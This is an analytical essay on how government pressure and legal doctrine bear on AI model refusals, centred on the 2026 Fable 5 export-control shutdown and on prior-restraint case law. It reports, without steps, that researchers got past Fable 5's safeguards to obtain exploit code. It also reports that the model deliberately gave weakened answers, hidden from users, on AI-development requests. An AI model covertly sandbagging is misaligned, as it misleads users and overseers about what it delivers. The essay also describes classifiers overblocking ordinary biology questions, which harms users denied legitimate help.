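At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing Bloomberg's copy of the letter, reports that Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

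Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. He offered no facts to support this and did not mention cybersecurity safeguards. As background, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

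The two sides disagree about how serious this was and about what happened before the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the government had first tried to get the company to pause. If these accounts are right, the order began as an informal request, which the public would probably never have heard about if Anthropic had agreed.

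Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its own tests, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. Within two days, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

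The government's role in this shutdown is clear without *Bantam Books*. Lawyers argued instead about whether export law allowed it. The Commerce Department had often used "is informed" letters, which tell one company privately that it needs a licence, to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Users of Fable 5 receive answers, but the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls or rents. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export. It adds that Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it.

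Lutnick's reliance on military intelligence raised another problem. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation he cited concerns a defined set of countries, but he restricted access for foreigners of every nationality. Rozenshtein, by contrast, thought the authority plausible on its face. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone develop a cyberweapon. On that theory, a ban on all foreign access would require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one.

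EFF, a digital-rights group that fought export controls on encryption software in the 1990s, also objected on free-expression grounds. It argues that people need such tools to communicate, and that the courts that recognised code as speech in the encryption cases faced the same kind of overreach. The comparison is reasonable, but those cases were about publishing code, and a court might treat the use of a commercial service differently.

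One customer, Legion LegalTech, did sue. It is an American company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers and that Fable 5 and its output were "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's sanctions powers. Legion was in a much better position than the plaintiffs in *Murthy* because it knew exactly who had caused the loss of access and when. But it dropped the suit once access came back, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court has ruled on the order.

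The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, reserving the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He also recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards and releases. On June 30 he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The company conceded that the classifier would flag more harmless coding requests than before.

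### What Commerce approved and what SpeechMap suspects

Officials tested the new safeguards and approved the model that contains them, so people are nearly right to call the new classifier government-approved. Anthropic says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Steptoe, a law firm, adds that Anthropic promised to search for weaknesses in its own security, involve officials in later releases and report misuse of its models. None of this shows that officials decided how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it.

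SpeechMap, a project that measures what models will and won't help people say, goes much further in its essay, which it drafted with Fable 5's help. It writes that a government agency reviewed and approved the classifiers' thresholds, and concludes that Anthropic can no longer loosen the cybersecurity filter even if it wants to. It also raises a suspicion about the biology filter, which had nothing to do with Amazon's report. Officials may have asked for nothing on biology, they may have been ready to make demands but found that the filter already met them, or they may have made demands in private that didn't require Anthropic to change anything. SpeechMap points out that an outsider couldn't tell these cases apart.

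Anthropic's later conduct is some evidence against the stronger claims, such as the prediction that it could not loosen its cybersecurity filter. On August 7, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. According to the company's later *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions from the cybersecurity filter, partly because the new model is allowed to help find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what Amazon had reported in June. The prediction was therefore wrong, at least as an unqualified claim. Anthropic doesn't say whether it consulted Commerce about either change, so it may still need the government's consent in practice.

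SpeechMap also says that nobody could recover the origin of these restrictions "even in principle". This seems too pessimistic. If officials made a demand about biology, people at Commerce and Anthropic know about it, and some of them probably wrote it down. A company that restricts its model only because it fears a future order might leave less evidence, but its staff would normally still discuss the reasons.

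Its legal worry is harder to dismiss. *Vullo* concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, whereas Commerce was apparently worried about hacking. A security researcher whose request Fable 5 blocked in July would therefore struggle to meet that test. Causation would also be hard to show under *Murthy*, because Fable 5 had blocked many such requests before any official complained. In SpeechMap's own early measurements, the model's behaviour had changed on only a small fraction of prompts.

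The order may also have influenced other companies. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. Users who were left out could not have learned from the model itself that officials were involved.

### A Chinese regulation, a senator's complaint and a threat from Missouri

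China publishes its requirements for developers. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Generated content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite the subversion of state power, harm the country's image or undermine national unity. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

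A technical standard from 2024 requires a developer to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it gets in a test. The developer must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Rather than have a chatbot refuse every question that mentions China, the authorities evidently want it to refuse certain things and answer the rest acceptably.

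Neither free-expression standard directly constrains these rules. The First Amendment does not bind China, which has signed but never ratified the Covenant that contains Article 19. The rules do not formally apply when someone in Sydney runs a downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model, but any caution that DeepSeek trained into the model to satisfy them remains. Two models can also refuse the same request when the rules apply to only one of their developers. For example, the rules do not explain why Claude would not write the flyers about Xi Jinping, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

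In October 2025 US Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive that Gemma, a model Google publishes for developers, had invented an allegation of sexual misconduct against her. She demanded that Google shut the model down until the company could control it. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try the model, but left it available to developers. The company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer product or as a source of factual answers.

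This was a withdrawal of access, not a refusal. Blackburn had a legitimate grievance, since a false accusation of a serious crime can be defamatory under long-established law. Still, rather than just correcting the answer about her, Google removed the simplest way for ordinary people to ask Gemma questions.

In July 2025 the Missouri attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to object to opinions their chatbots had allegedly given. The chatbots had allegedly put Donald Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called the answers misleading and suggested that they might break Missouri's consumer-protection law. He demanded a huge quantity of internal documents about how the companies suppress or select material. Missouri had complained of much the same kind of pressure as a plaintiff in *Murthy*, with Bailey leading its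 case.

Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey may enforce consumer law but may not threaten enforcement to change what a chatbot says about a president. That seems right under *Vullo*. Bailey had legal power over the companies, he mentioned consequences, and he was complaining about political speech. But he may not have been trying to win in court. Evelyn Douek pointed out to Platformer that demands like this can turn up embarrassing emails, and that the formal rule matters little if companies would rather appease a politician than resist. A company could avoid such a dispute by training its chatbot to stop ranking presidents.

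### Documents, dates and published requests

An auditor should first ask the developer for every written demand or request that officials have made about the model's behaviour, and for notes of calls and meetings. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a good template. It contains twelve questions that four members of the House of Representatives put to Lutnick during the Fable 5 shutdown. They asked when anyone in the executive branch first raised a concern and through what channel, whether officials had requested a voluntary pause, what facts they had shared, and whether other models could do the same things. The developer knows the answers to several of these questions, so an auditor can put those to the company directly.

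The auditor also needs the dates on which the developer changed its written policy, training, system prompt and classifiers, because in *Murthy* the platforms' earlier removals badly weakened the plaintiffs' case. Some of these dates are public. Willison (2026) reproduces a notice about the June suspension that instructed Claude to treat the export controls like any other political topic and not to share personal opinions about them. Anyone with successive versions of such a text can see when an instruction appeared. Training changes can't be dated from public texts in this way, so the auditor has to ask for internal records or test older versions of the model.

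The third thing to ask for is a published report of government requests. Google has published counts of official requests to remove content since 2010, but a suggestion that a model be more careful about some subject does not fit easily into that format. A useful report would count requests about a model's answers separately and include informal requests and those the developer rejected. SpeechMap wants developers to go further and publish who asked for what, under what authority and by what standard. Developers might have to delay publishing some details of requests about security work, but they would rarely have to delay disclosing that a request was made. Even a report of no requests would be useful, because a later lawsuit or leak could show it to be false.

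The published letters are enough to attribute Fable 5's June shutdown to the government. The July classifier is harder to attribute because Anthropic trained it while an order backed by criminal penalties was keeping its best public model off the market. An auditor should treat the classifier as partly the government's until the company produces the messages exchanged between June 12 and June 30. The biology filter looks like Anthropic's own decision, because it predates the order and the company has since relaxed it.

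A Chinese provider's refusal to criticise the Communist Party has a published legal basis, so the auditor mainly needs to find out how the provider carried out the rule. The auditor can ask the service in China and the downloadable model the same questions, because a refusal that appears only in the service probably comes from a filter there. The provider's bank of questions to refuse would be better evidence. The auditor should not assume that a similar refusal by a developer outside China has the same cause.

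Blackburn's letter probably prompted the withdrawal of Gemma, given how quickly Google acted. But a single senator can't fine or prosecute a company, and Google had its own reasons to keep an unreliable model away from the public. Without an internal message showing that staff feared retaliation, the auditor should record the withdrawal as Google's response to criticism, note the date and attach the letter.

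Missouri presents the opposite problem, because the threat is in writing but there is no known change in the chatbots' answers. The auditor should compare how each company's models ranked presidents before and after July 2025. If a company's models had begun to decline the question that autumn, the auditor would next ask for everything the company's staff wrote about Bailey's letter.

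## Testing a refusal against the law on prior restraint

An American court will not call a refusal a prior restraint if no official was behind it. Comparing the two can still help a developer. Writers and judges have objected for nearly four centuries to stopping a text before anyone can read it, and many of their objections are to the method, which a private company can copy without meaning to.

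### Why timing matters

In 1643 the English Parliament ordered that nobody could print a book without approval from an appointed licenser. Printers also had to enter each book in the register of the Stationers' Company, a private guild that helped to hunt down illegal presses. John Milton attacked the system the next year in *Areopagitica*, which he published without a licence. He argued that people reach the truth by comparing good books with bad ones. He also argued that anyone wise enough to judge every new book would hate the job, so it would fall to ignorant or careless people. He complained that an author who thought of an improvement while the book was at the printer's would have to ask permission again. But he would not have tolerated Catholic books, and he thought the authorities could burn a harmful book once it had appeared.

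In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone used this distinction to define liberty of the press. It consists, he wrote, in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and anyone who publishes something illegal must take the consequences. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), Chief Justice Hughes quoted both Blackstone and his critics, who argued that press freedom would be a mockery if the state had to let a harmless pamphlet appear but could then punish its author. American law has since limited punishment as well, but it still treats prior restraint as worse.

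Justice Blackmun gave the usual reason for treating prior restraint as worse than later punishment in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Southeastern Promotions, Ltd. v. Conrad* (1975), a dispute over the rock musical *Hair*. A free society, he wrote, would rather punish the few who abuse free speech than "throttle them and all others beforehand", and it is always difficult to know in advance what someone will say. A prosecutor has to prove in court that an actual text broke the law, usually after the public has had a chance to read it, whereas a licenser can keep a text from the public just by withholding approval.

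The law's preference for punishment after publication over prior restraint isn't always obviously right. An author who misjudges a criminal law can spend years in prison, which is worse than being refused a licence for a book, and fear of prison may silence more people than a licenser would.

### What American courts still allow

*Near* began with a Minnesota law that let courts close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In autumn 1927, the *Saturday Press* of Minneapolis ran nine issues claiming that a Jewish gangster controlled the city's rackets and that the chief of police took part in graft. The county attorney, whom the paper had also attacked, obtained an order closing it permanently. Its owner, Jay Near, could publish again only if he satisfied a court about the new paper's character, and he risked a year in jail if he misjudged what the court would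 accept. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was censorship.

The judge relied on what Near had already published to restrain what he might publish next. The Supreme Court treated this as a prior restraint, even though no licenser had read the *Saturday Press* before it went to print. Hughes also objected to the burden on Near, who could save his paper only by proving that his charges were true and that he had made them with good motives and for justifiable ends.

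Hughes allowed some exceptions. In wartime a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or troop locations. It could also act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government. Officials who thought a paper had libelled them could still sue it after publication.

In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to use the national-security exception to suppress the Pentagon Papers, the classified study of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled four days after the argument, in a few unsigned paragraphs, holding only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The justices gave their reasons separately, so the exact test is uncertain. According to FindLaw's *New York Times v. United States Case Study*, Justice Brennan would have allowed a restraint only in wartime,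 and only if publication would inevitably, directly and immediately endanger troops or something comparable. Justice Stewart looked for direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. Justice Douglas reviewed the material that the government had listed privately for the Court and noted that it was all history, none of it more recent than 1968. He thought that even the temporary orders, in force for more than a week, flouted the First Amendment.

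The U.S. Supreme Court's *Nebraska Press Assn. v. Stuart* (1976) set press freedom against the right to a fair trial. Prosecutors had charged Erwin Simants with murdering six people, and the trial judge barred news organisations from reporting his confessions. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the order. The judge could have moved or postponed the trial, or questioned jurors about what they had read. The murders took place in Sutherland, a town of about 850 people according to the case's entry in Middle Tennessee State University's online First Amendment encyclopedia. The justices also doubted that the order would work, because they expected rumours to spread there whatever the papers printed.

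Most refusal policies require much less to justify a refusal, since developers typically ask whether an answer could contribute to harm. The justices asked how certain, how soon and how serious the harm would be, and in the Nebraska case they also asked whether preventing publication would avert it and whether a milder measure would be enough. A refusal to help locate a troopship in wartime would easily pass these tests, but Copilot's refusal to summarise a published magazine article about the war in Gaza would fail almost all of them.

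### Stricter and looser rules elsewhere

European judges are more willing to accept prior restraints. Peter Wright, a retired officer of MI5, the British security service, wrote a memoir called *Spycatcher* that accused the service of breaking the law. In 1986 English courts barred the *Observer* and the *Guardian* from printing what he had disclosed. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the European Court of Human Rights said that the European Convention does not forbid prior restraints as such, but that judges must examine them with the greatest care, especially when they affect the press, because news goes stale quickly. The Court voted fourteen to ten to accept the injunctions up to July 1987, when the book came out in the United States. It unanimously found that the injunctions violated the Convention after that, because the information was no longer secret.

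*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) is closer to what happens when a classifier blocks too much. A Turkish court ordered one website blocked for insulting the memory of Atatürk, the founder of the republic. The site was hosted on Google Sites, and the telecoms authority said the only way to block it was to block the whole service. Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic site, which had nothing to do with the case. The European Court found a violation. It held that a state that blocks material in advance needs a legal framework that keeps the ban narrow and lets a court review it, and that the Turkish judges had not considered how much unrelated material would be blocked.

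Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights is the strictest of the three. It forbids prior censorship but allows states to impose liability after publication. Its one exception lets states regulate access to public entertainments to protect children and adolescents. Chile's film board banned Martin Scorsese's *The Last Temptation of Christ* in 1988 and later approved it for adults, but the Chilean courts overturned the approval. In 2001 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the ban violated Article 13 and ordered Chile to remove film censorship from its law, which meant amending the constitution.

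A developer that applied Article 13 literally could set age limits but could never refuse an adult's request. It would have to supply instructions for making nerve gas and rely on the police to deal with any misuse, which hardly anyone wants. The European approach is a more practical standard for a company because it allows some blocking in advance and focuses on how narrow the blocking is and who can review it.

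### Six features, scored on three refusals

Six features that make a restraint suspect recur in these cases: it acts before publication, an official decides, nobody hears the speaker first, the speaker must act to overcome it, it catches lawful expression, and it leaves no text by which others could judge the decision.

The table scores three refusals on these features. Two are the familiar cases of Claude refusing to write a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and Copilot refusing to summarise two published documents. The third comes from the first days of Fable 5. SpeechMap cites tests by The Verge and NBC News in which the model's biology filter sent a weaker model questions such as what mitochondria are or how mRNA vaccines work.

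| Feature | Claude: flyer about Xi | Copilot: published documents | Fable 5: basic biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts before publication | Yes | No, both were already public | Mostly no, since the user wants to learn something |
| An official decides | None known | None known | None known |
| No hearing first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Burden on the user | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a weaker model answers |
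| Catches lawful expression | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaves nothing to judge | Yes | No, anyone can read the originals | Partly, since a weaker answer exists |

The official matters more than anything else on the list, so counting the rows would be misleading. Licensing was dangerous mainly because rulers could use it to protect themselves from criticism, much as the county attorney in Minneapolis used the nuisance law. Anthropic has no obvious interest in protecting Xi's reputation, but the refusal shields a ruler from criticism whether or not anyone intended it to. That makes it more troubling than an overbroad filter on biology.

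The scores for hearings and burdens also need qualification. The promoters of *Hair* waited more than five months for a court to review the city's refusal, whereas a user can rephrase a request in seconds, although the new request goes to the same model. If the model asks why the user wants the information, the user has to show good motives, rather as Near did, and the model usually can't check the answer.

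A refusal also depends on a prediction. The officials who rejected *Hair* had neither seen it nor read the script, and even the script would have been of little help. Blackmun noted that no actor had to appear in the nude scene and that the number who did varied between performances. A classifier that reads only the request must likewise predict the answer, while one that reads the finished answer can judge the actual text. The developer could then keep a sample of blocked answers, while protecting users' privacy, and have people check how often the filter was wrong.

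SpeechMap emphasizes the last feature, arguing that a post blocked by a platform at least existed as a draft, whereas a text that a model declines to write never exists. This is true of that particular text, but outsiders can get a fair idea of what is missing by changing one detail and asking again. For example, the flyers that Claude wrote against Trump are a good guide to what the flyers against Xi would have contained.

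### Declining to help with the writing

Calling the missing flyer a restraint assumes that someone can restrain speech by not helping with it. SpeechMap defends that assumption by comparing AI models to the printing press. Under licensing, the authorities controlled the press because it produced speech on a large scale, and opponents of censorship objected even though people could still say what they liked in the town square. SpeechMap argues that people are coming to do much of their professional, civic and personal writing with AI models, so a subject the models avoid takes more effort to write about than others. SpeechMap calls this extra effort a tax, not a ban, and expects it to discourage people from writing about that subject.

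Defenders of developers reply that the user can still write and publish the essay, so nobody has restrained anything. SpeechMap concedes that this is true today but says it becomes less true every year.

A model is more like a secretary or a ghostwriter than a printing press, because it helps users decide what to say, while a press only made copies. People have not generally thought that a ghostwriter who turns down a job is censoring the client. A writer who was refused a licence had no lawful way to print a finished manuscript, whereas a user who finishes an essay without Claude can still publish it online to the same readers. The closest modern equivalent of the press is the platform or web host that carries the essay.

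The reply also has a weak point, because it assumes the user writes easily. Someone working in a second language, or someone with a disability that makes writing slow, may find the extra effort so great that they never write the text. The extra effort therefore varies between users, and researchers could measure it by timing people with and without the model's help.

A burden on speech can be objectionable without amounting to a ban. In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on the advertising income of newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week, nearly all of which opposed Senator Huey Long, the state's dominant politician. The papers could still print, but the tax was suspicious because of whom it fell on. A model that readily helps critics of Trump but not critics of Xi is suspicious for the same reason, and SpeechMap's word "tax" describes this problem better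 than "prior restraint" does.

In *Governing AI R&D*, an analysis of how American courts might treat limits on AI, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that text a person produces with a language model is probably that person's own protected speech, made with a tool. They doubt a court would be persuaded by the objection that a painter controls a brush far more closely than a user controls a model. If they are right, a law forbidding models to draft flyers about a president would restrict the citizens who wanted the flyers, and SpeechMap would have a strong case against the government that passed it. A developer whose model refused to draft the flyers still wouldn't be a censor under this argument, but it would find it harder to defend the refusal purely as an editor's choice about its own publication, since the user would be at least a co-author.

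### A city theatre and a private one

*Southeastern Promotions* is the best authority for the view that withholding a tool is a restraint. In October 1971 a New York company asked to stage *Hair* for six days at the Tivoli, a theatre in Chattanooga, Tennessee. The board that ran the city's theatres rejected the request after a brief discussion, although no other show had booked the dates. It gave no written reasons and said only that the show would not be "in the best interest of the community".

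The company could still have performed *Hair* in any private theatre that would take it. Blackmun doubted that any other theatre in Chattanooga had the seats, acoustics and stage equipment the show needed, but wrote that it would have made no difference if one had. The government may not close a suitable place to a speaker just because another is available. The board's refusal was a prior restraint even if it did not keep *Hair* out of the city. It was unconstitutional because the board had no procedure for getting a prompt court decision.

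This seems to fully answer the developers' defenders. The board declined to lend its stage for *Hair* but did not forbid anyone to perform it, and the company's ability to go elsewhere did not excuse the board.

Nearly all of this depended on the city's control of the theatre, which is a problem for SpeechMap. The city only leased the Tivoli, on a long term, from a private owner, but it was enough that public officials decided who could use a place dedicated to public performance. Justice Rehnquist disagreed. He argued in his dissent that a street is open to everyone but a theatre has to choose its shows, and he asked whether a city's opera house would now have to accept rock musicals. He agreed, though, that a city may not run its theatre like a private one, "free to judge on a content basis alone" which plays to put on. He assumed that a private theatre may do that, and *Hudgens*, decided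 a year later, supports that assumption.

It makes sense to treat the two kinds of owner differently because a government that can shut a speaker out of one hall can usually shut them out of all its others, and it can back its decisions with the police. A developer can't make its competitors refuse. If Chattanooga offered residents a writing assistant that declined to draft flyers against the mayor, the city could not defend itself by pointing out that ChatGPT was available. If ChatGPT declined the same request, OpenAI could reasonably argue that Claude was available. The refusal could still leave the user worse off, just as *Hair* would have been worse off in a hall with bad acoustics.

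### The hydrogen bomb article

Dangerous technical knowledge is the hardest case for opponents of refusals, and one American judge has faced it directly. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, saying that everything in the article was already public, and the government sued.

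In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred *The Progressive* from publishing the technical parts of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He believed this was the first injunction of its kind against a publication in American history. Warren found that some of the concepts in the article were not public, and he thought that even the public facts took skill to select and combine. Building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of inventive scientists, so he did not think anybody could do it in a basement. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid spending a lot of time on approaches that don't work. In the late 1930s, a French team working on the nuclear chain reaction overlooked a seemingly elementary idea, and it took about a year for any physicist to notice.

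Warren could see no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also saw a "disparity of risk" between the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly silencing the magazine would do serious harm to press freedom, but people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a law or correct a judge's error. If he wrongly let the magazine publish, he might help to bring about a nuclear war, which nobody could correct.

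Much of this reasoning applies with more force to a language model. A model can find and combine scattered facts far faster than Morland could, so "it's all on the internet" is a weaker argument for answering than it sounds. It can also correct mistakes while the user works, which a magazine article can't. Warren relayed a warning from the Federation of American Scientists that genetic engineering might one day both produce means of destruction that nobody ought to publish and raise policy questions that badly needed public discussion.

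The case also shows how narrow such a refusal should be. The government asked only to remove certain technical passages, and Morland was still free to attack official secrecy. Warren had sworn statements from both sides, including one from the physicist Hans Bethe, who said that the article's design was not in the public literature. That kind of evidence could not have supported an injunction against an explanation of mitochondria. A model that follows Warren's reasoning would discuss a weapon's history, politics and basic science, and withhold the details that would help someone build it faster.

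The disparity of risk is dangerous as a standalone argument, because anyone who can imagine a large enough catastrophe can use it to justify suppressing almost anything, however unlikely the catastrophe is. Warren also had to find that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable. It is hard to see how he could call it immediate when he thought the article would only speed up some country's bomb programme. Mark and Scher expect a government that wanted to classify AI research as secret to face the same three requirements. A developer can withhold an answer on much weaker grounds, and no opposing lawyer will ask it for evidence.

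The injunction lasted only a few months. The magazine went back to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin and argued that the bomb's three key concepts were now in the public domain. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, the government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. A developer should therefore check which details are already available from textbooks and rival models, including models anyone can download. If the same details are available from all of them, one more refusal mostly inconveniences honest users. If they aren't, Warren's point about time still has some force, because a delay can be worthwhile even if the secret eventually gets out.

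### Answering first and banning later

Blackstone's preference for punishment over restraint suggests an alternative to refusing. A developer could answer nearly everything, watch for abuse and act against the people responsible. But it can't fine or jail anyone. Beyond a warning or a report to the police, its only real penalty is restricting or closing the user's account.

The developer doesn't need its own penalty for most political and creative writing, and it doesn't need to refuse the flyer about Xi or put the user under surveillance. A person who publishes a libel can be held responsible in court even if a model drafted it, just as Near could be for what he printed.

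Punishing a user after a model has given them a weapon design is too late. They keep the answer after losing the account, and can probably open another one. If they run a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer won't know what they asked. In this case, Warren's argument about mistakes that nobody can correct supports refusing.

Monitoring makes most sense for fraud and harassment, where a single request often looks innocent. A request for one letter in a bank's name might be for a training course, but requests for two hundred, each addressed to a different pensioner, probably aren't. A developer that looks at the pattern of requests can help the person running the course and stop the fraudster, while one that relies on refusals alone has to either refuse both or help both.

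A ban, however, is harsher than a refusal. It resembles the order in *Near* because the developer uses what someone has already written as a reason to stop them from writing anything else with the model, including job applications and birthday invitations. A refusal stops one text, so a user who is wrongly refused loses a few minutes, while one who is wrongly banned may lose a tool that their work depends on.

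Monitoring also affects people who have done nothing wrong. Someone who thinks a stranger may read their conversations will be careful when asking about an illness, an abusive partner or the government. Automatic filters scan every request too, but they can block one without recording it or showing it to a person. Officials can also demand records, so a dissident would often be better off with a plain refusal than with a helpful answer that stays on file.

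A security researcher who keeps setting off a filter might prefer to accept close monitoring in return for full answers. Developers could offer this, and Anthropic's limited release of Mythos 5 was similar. But a user who has to apply for access before asking a question is applying for a licence, much as Milton's printer had to. The U.S. Supreme Court requires cities that issue parade permits to have "narrow, objective, and definite standards", and developers could adopt the same rule for deciding which researchers to trust.

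## Giving users notice, reasons and a way to contest a refusal

American courts let officials screen some material in advance, but only under a strict procedure. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the Maryland State Board of Censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have licensed the film, but convicted him for failing to seek a license. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

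Justice Brennan objected to Maryland's procedure after the board refused a film, not to every requirement that films be submitted first. The exhibitor had to go to court and prove that the law protected the film, which could not be shown in the meantime, and no rule required the courts to decide quickly. In the only reported case that gave dates, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Freedman's own case took two years to reach the Supreme Court, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Freedman v. Maryland*. Brennan thought that censors would tend to ban too much because their job is to censor, and he noted that Maryland's Court of Appeals had overruled the board in every reported case.

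He required three safeguards. The censor must carry the burden of proving that the film is unprotected. Any ban before a court rules must be brief, so the censor must either license the film or go to court within a short fixed time. And the court must decide promptly. He cited as a model a New York procedure for obscene books that required the judge to rule within two days of the hearing. Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, would have abolished film censorship no matter how quick the procedure was.

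Brennan also saw that few people would contest a refusal. A cinema might not think one film was worth a lawsuit, and the film's distributor could show it in most of the country anyway. When a chatbot declines a question, the user has even less at stake and can try another model in seconds. A developer therefore can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its refusals are right.

### What a developer can build

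A developer that bears the burden of proof has to be able to justify each block under a rule it wrote beforehand. A student shouldn't have to explain why they want to know about mitochondria. The developer also has to tell users when it has refused, since they can't contest a refusal they haven't noticed. The notice should give the true reason and the rule behind it, and name the weaker model if one answered instead.

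When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it did the opposite for one kind of request. A paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, the document that sets out its safety testing, disclosed that Fable 5 would give deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, and that this was "not visible to the user" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, including some who usually side with the company. A day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible.

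Anthropic's current system is much better. When a classifier blocks a request, programmers receive a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and a short explanation, according to the company's guide *Refusals and fallback*. If another model answers, the response names that model. Ordinary users get a notice of the switch and a label on the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. They can also turn switching off, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation.

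The information users get still has gaps. The category is sometimes blank, and the sample explanation, that the request "could enable cyber harm", does little more than repeat the category. In July SpeechMap complained that the pop-up in the consumer app did not show what had triggered it. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a user who uploads ten documents needs to know if one of them set off the filter, and which one.

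Blocks can also last longer than they need to. After a switch, the app stays on the weaker model for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. For programmers who use automatic switching, Anthropic sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Those later answers name the model but lack the marker that shows a switch. Anthropic skips the stronger model to avoid charging people for attempts that would probably fail again, which is sensible. But a harmless follow-up then gets the weaker model because of an earlier question, and Brennan's second safeguard would favour checking it afresh.

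The way to contest a refusal is the weakest part. A user can press "Send feedback", which Anthropic says helps it narrow the filters, but the company doesn't promise a reply. People doing defensive security work can apply for verified access to Opus, a less capable model. That could spare them future blocks on Opus, but nobody reviews the block they are complaining about. A developer could add a button that sends the request to a slower, more accurate check, and then to a person if the user still objects, with a published time limit for each step.

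Anthropic could also give refunds. It charges for some requests, including those in biology, that its classifiers refuse before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to deter people from probing the safeguards on a large scale, and Anthropic says it chose categories with low error rates. But a biologist whose request is blocked by mistake still pays for it, which is roughly the arrangement Brennan objected to.

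### False explanations

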